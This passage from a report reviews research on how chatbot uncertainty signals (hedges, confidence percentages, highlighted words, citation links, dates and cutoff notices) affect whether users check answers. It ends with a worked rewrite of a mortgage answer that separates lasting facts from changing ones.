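The figures for logic questions cover only cases where a person first chose a different answer from the AI's, so they aren't comparable with the other figures. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. In each trial the AI was wrong about half the time, much more often than a good chatbot is on everyday questions, which makes caution look more valuable than it usually would be.

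### Hedges and percentages

Verbal hedges are easy to use because people only have to notice them. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, first-person hedges on half of the answers raised people's overall accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's unclear, but", raised it only to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. A group with no AI got 74% right, mostly by searching the web. First-person hedges therefore restored most of the accuracy people lost by using an unreliable assistant, but didn't make the assistant better than having none.

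The researchers placed the hedges at random, so right answers were hedged as often as wrong ones. Even on wrong answers with no hedge, people who saw hedges elsewhere were right about 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw none. The hedges apparently made people more careful in general. That could be a drawback in a mixed answer, where doubt about the interest rate shouldn't make people doubt the formula.

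Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which how sure a model sounded matched how sure it was. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Users who know that an answer is doubtful still need some way to find a better one.

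The exact wording that introduces an answer also affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". All the rates are multiples of four percentage points, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. Still, a developer can't assume that two phrases with similar meanings will have the same effect.

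Percentages look more exact, but users have to know what they measure. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about them. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was right, and others how closely it matched its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so users didn't need to.

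In the large experiment, the chatbot's stated confidence had little effect on how accurate people thought its answers were, whether it appeared as a label, as a percentage (85% or 30%) or in words. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. This shows that people give such signals little weight, but it can't show how much an accurate signal would help someone choose. The researchers assigned confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, and they asked for ratings, not decisions.

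It is also hard to get an accurate confidence percentage from a model. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who trusted the percentages would check too little on hard questions, where checking matters most.

### Highlighted words and warnings

Highlighting could mark a doubtful figure and leave a sound explanation unmarked. In the trial by Villavicencio and colleagues, darker red meant that the model had given a word a lower probability. People who saw the highlighting agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. They may have taken the unmarked words as confirmed. On the logic questions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, highlighting made people follow the AI less often, again whether it was right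 or wrong. Neither trial shows that highlighting helps people separate good claims from bad ones.

Both trials based the colours on word probabilities, which often don't reveal outdated facts. A former coach's name could stay unmarked, and an unusual but correct word might turn red.

Scores for each reasoning step had a different side effect in the medical trial. People opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the scores alone. With only 48 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate change in accuracy, but the drop in checking is a bad sign because the scores are supposed to encourage people to check.

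On the logic questions, only the simplest aid significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. This aid was a fixed sentence asking people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. Final accuracy didn't clearly improve, though, and no aid improved the balance on a second task, estimating the number of objects in a picture. Each person answered only four questions, too few to show whether people would stop noticing a warning they saw every day.

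### Links to sources

Links require the most effort from users, who have to open a page, find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer. Kim and colleagues found that 189 of their 308 participants never opened one. On questions the AI got wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time when they opened links and 24% when they ignored them. They also spent about twice as long on each question when they opened links. Participants chose whether to open links, so those who did may have been more careful anyway, which could explain some of their advantage.

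A link can also raise trust without anyone opening it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less, so at least some of them noticed a poor match. The links in Kim and colleagues' trial were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The broadcasters' audit found that assistants' links are often worse, so links probably help less in practice than they did in that trial.

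Many chatbot answers appeal to an authority without giving a source the user can open. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed real conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. Among 368,644 answers that users could have checked, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Counting every kind of link and saved source would raise that share to about 1.5%. The records may omit some sources that users saw on screen, so the true share could be higher.

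Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers in their next message. This figure excludes users who checked elsewhere. A user who asks the chatbot "Are you sure?" is checking with the same system that made the claim.

### Dates and cutoff notices

An "as of" date and a training-cutoff notice are the aids best suited to changing facts. No published trial seems to have measured how either affects users' decisions, so the case for them rests on reasoning. With a date next to a figure, readers can see which claim may have expired and how old it is. With a general cutoff notice, they have to work out which claims are affected, and the notice may be wrong, since Pęzik and colleagues found that some models have more than one effective cutoff.

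People may overlook cutoff notices. *Academ-AI* (2024) collected academic articles whose authors appeared to have used AI without saying so, and 49% of them mentioned a chatbot's knowledge cutoff. One contained the statement that "as of my last knowledge update in September 2023", clinical data were limited. Neither its authors nor any editors or reviewers removed the phrase before publication. The 49% doesn't measure how often people miss such notices, because articles were identified for the collection by phrases like this one.

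Users can also put a date in their question. In Phan and Nguyen's test on Vietnam's reform, doing so corrected several models' answers. This helps only if the model has learned the newer fact, and the test did not measure whether users trusted the right answers.

There is even less evidence for other proposals. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues wanted short source excerpts next to the claims they support, and one suggested bolding the parts that need checking. But people's preferences don't reliably predict what helps them. In Villavicencio and colleagues' trial, scores for reasoning steps drew largely positive comments even though the scores reduced checking.

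### "Trust the method, check the name, number and date"

A user without any of these aids could trust the method in an answer but check the names, numbers and dates. This rule works well for the mortgage question, where the user would check the interest rate, and for software instructions, where the user would check the package name and version. No trial appears to have taught users this rule and measured the results. The three wrong answers that Warren and colleagues wrote for their experiment are a useful test of the rule.

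| Error in the answer | What the rule tells the user to check | Does the check catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Water a snake plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight | The temperature range, which is correct | No |
| Acceleration equals mass times force, so a 2 kg block pushed with 4 newtons accelerates at 8 m/s² | The result, 8 | Only if the user knows the right formula |
| Start labetalol at 500 mg twice daily | The dose | Yes |

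The rule catches only the wrong dose. The gardening answer's numbers are all correct, but its method is wrong. In the physics answer, a user who repeats the calculation with the chatbot's formula will get 8 again, although the right answer is 4 ÷ 2, or 2 m/s². A better check is to ask what the formula implies. If acceleration were mass times force, the same push would move a heavier block faster, and anyone who has pushed a loaded trolley knows that is false. The researchers made up these errors, so the table shows how the rule can fail but not how often.

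The rule of thumb is also weak for rules that have changed, because many outdated clinical recommendations contain no name or date to prompt a check. Another problem is that a model may state a rule correctly but misapply it. A user following the rule of thumb would trust the answer in both cases.

It also wastes effort on well-known facts, such as Einstein's birthday, that models rarely get wrong. A user who has to check everything may stop checking.

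Under a better version of the rule, users would check anything that may have changed or that few people write about, and would test a method's result before acting on it. This covers the guideline, the mortgage rate and the obscure birthday, and users would not need to check the answer about Einstein. The rule is harder to follow, because users have to know that guidelines change. They would also miss the bad advice about the snake plant unless they cared enough about the plant to look it up.

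### One answer, rewritten

A chatbot could do some of this sorting for the user. Suppose a model with no search tool, trained on text up to January 2026, answers a question about mortgage payments in December 2026:

> The average 30-year mortgage rate is 6.19%, so a $300,000 loan will cost you $1,835 a month. In the early years, most of each payment goes to interest. Your lender has to send you a Loan Estimate, a standard summary of the costs, within three business days of your application.

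All three sentences sound equally certain. The first is a year out of date. The second follows from how such loans work. The third describes a US regulation, which is a rule that the government could change. The same answer could read:

> With a fixed rate, you pay the same amount every month. In the early years, most of it goes towards interest. As of December 2025, the average 30-year rate was 6.19%, which gives a payment of $1,835 a month on $300,000, and US lenders had to send a Loan Estimate within three business days of an application. Before you decide, it's worth asking your lender for today's rate, because one percentage point more would add about $200 a month. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's website has the current rule on Loan Estimates.

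The part with a date remains true after the rate changes. The last part lists two things to check and where to check them, and the $200 figure shows why checking is worthwhile. The regulation is grouped with the interest rate because both can change, even though the regulation is a rule and the rate is a particular fact.

This proposed format could backfire. Readers might assume they needn't check the part labeled "How it works", much as people opened fewer links when they saw scores for each reasoning step. The model might also sort its claims incorrectly, such as by putting an outdated safety limit under "How it works". A trial could give one group of users the original answer and another the rewritten one, let both search the web, and count how many in each group find the current payment of $2,038.
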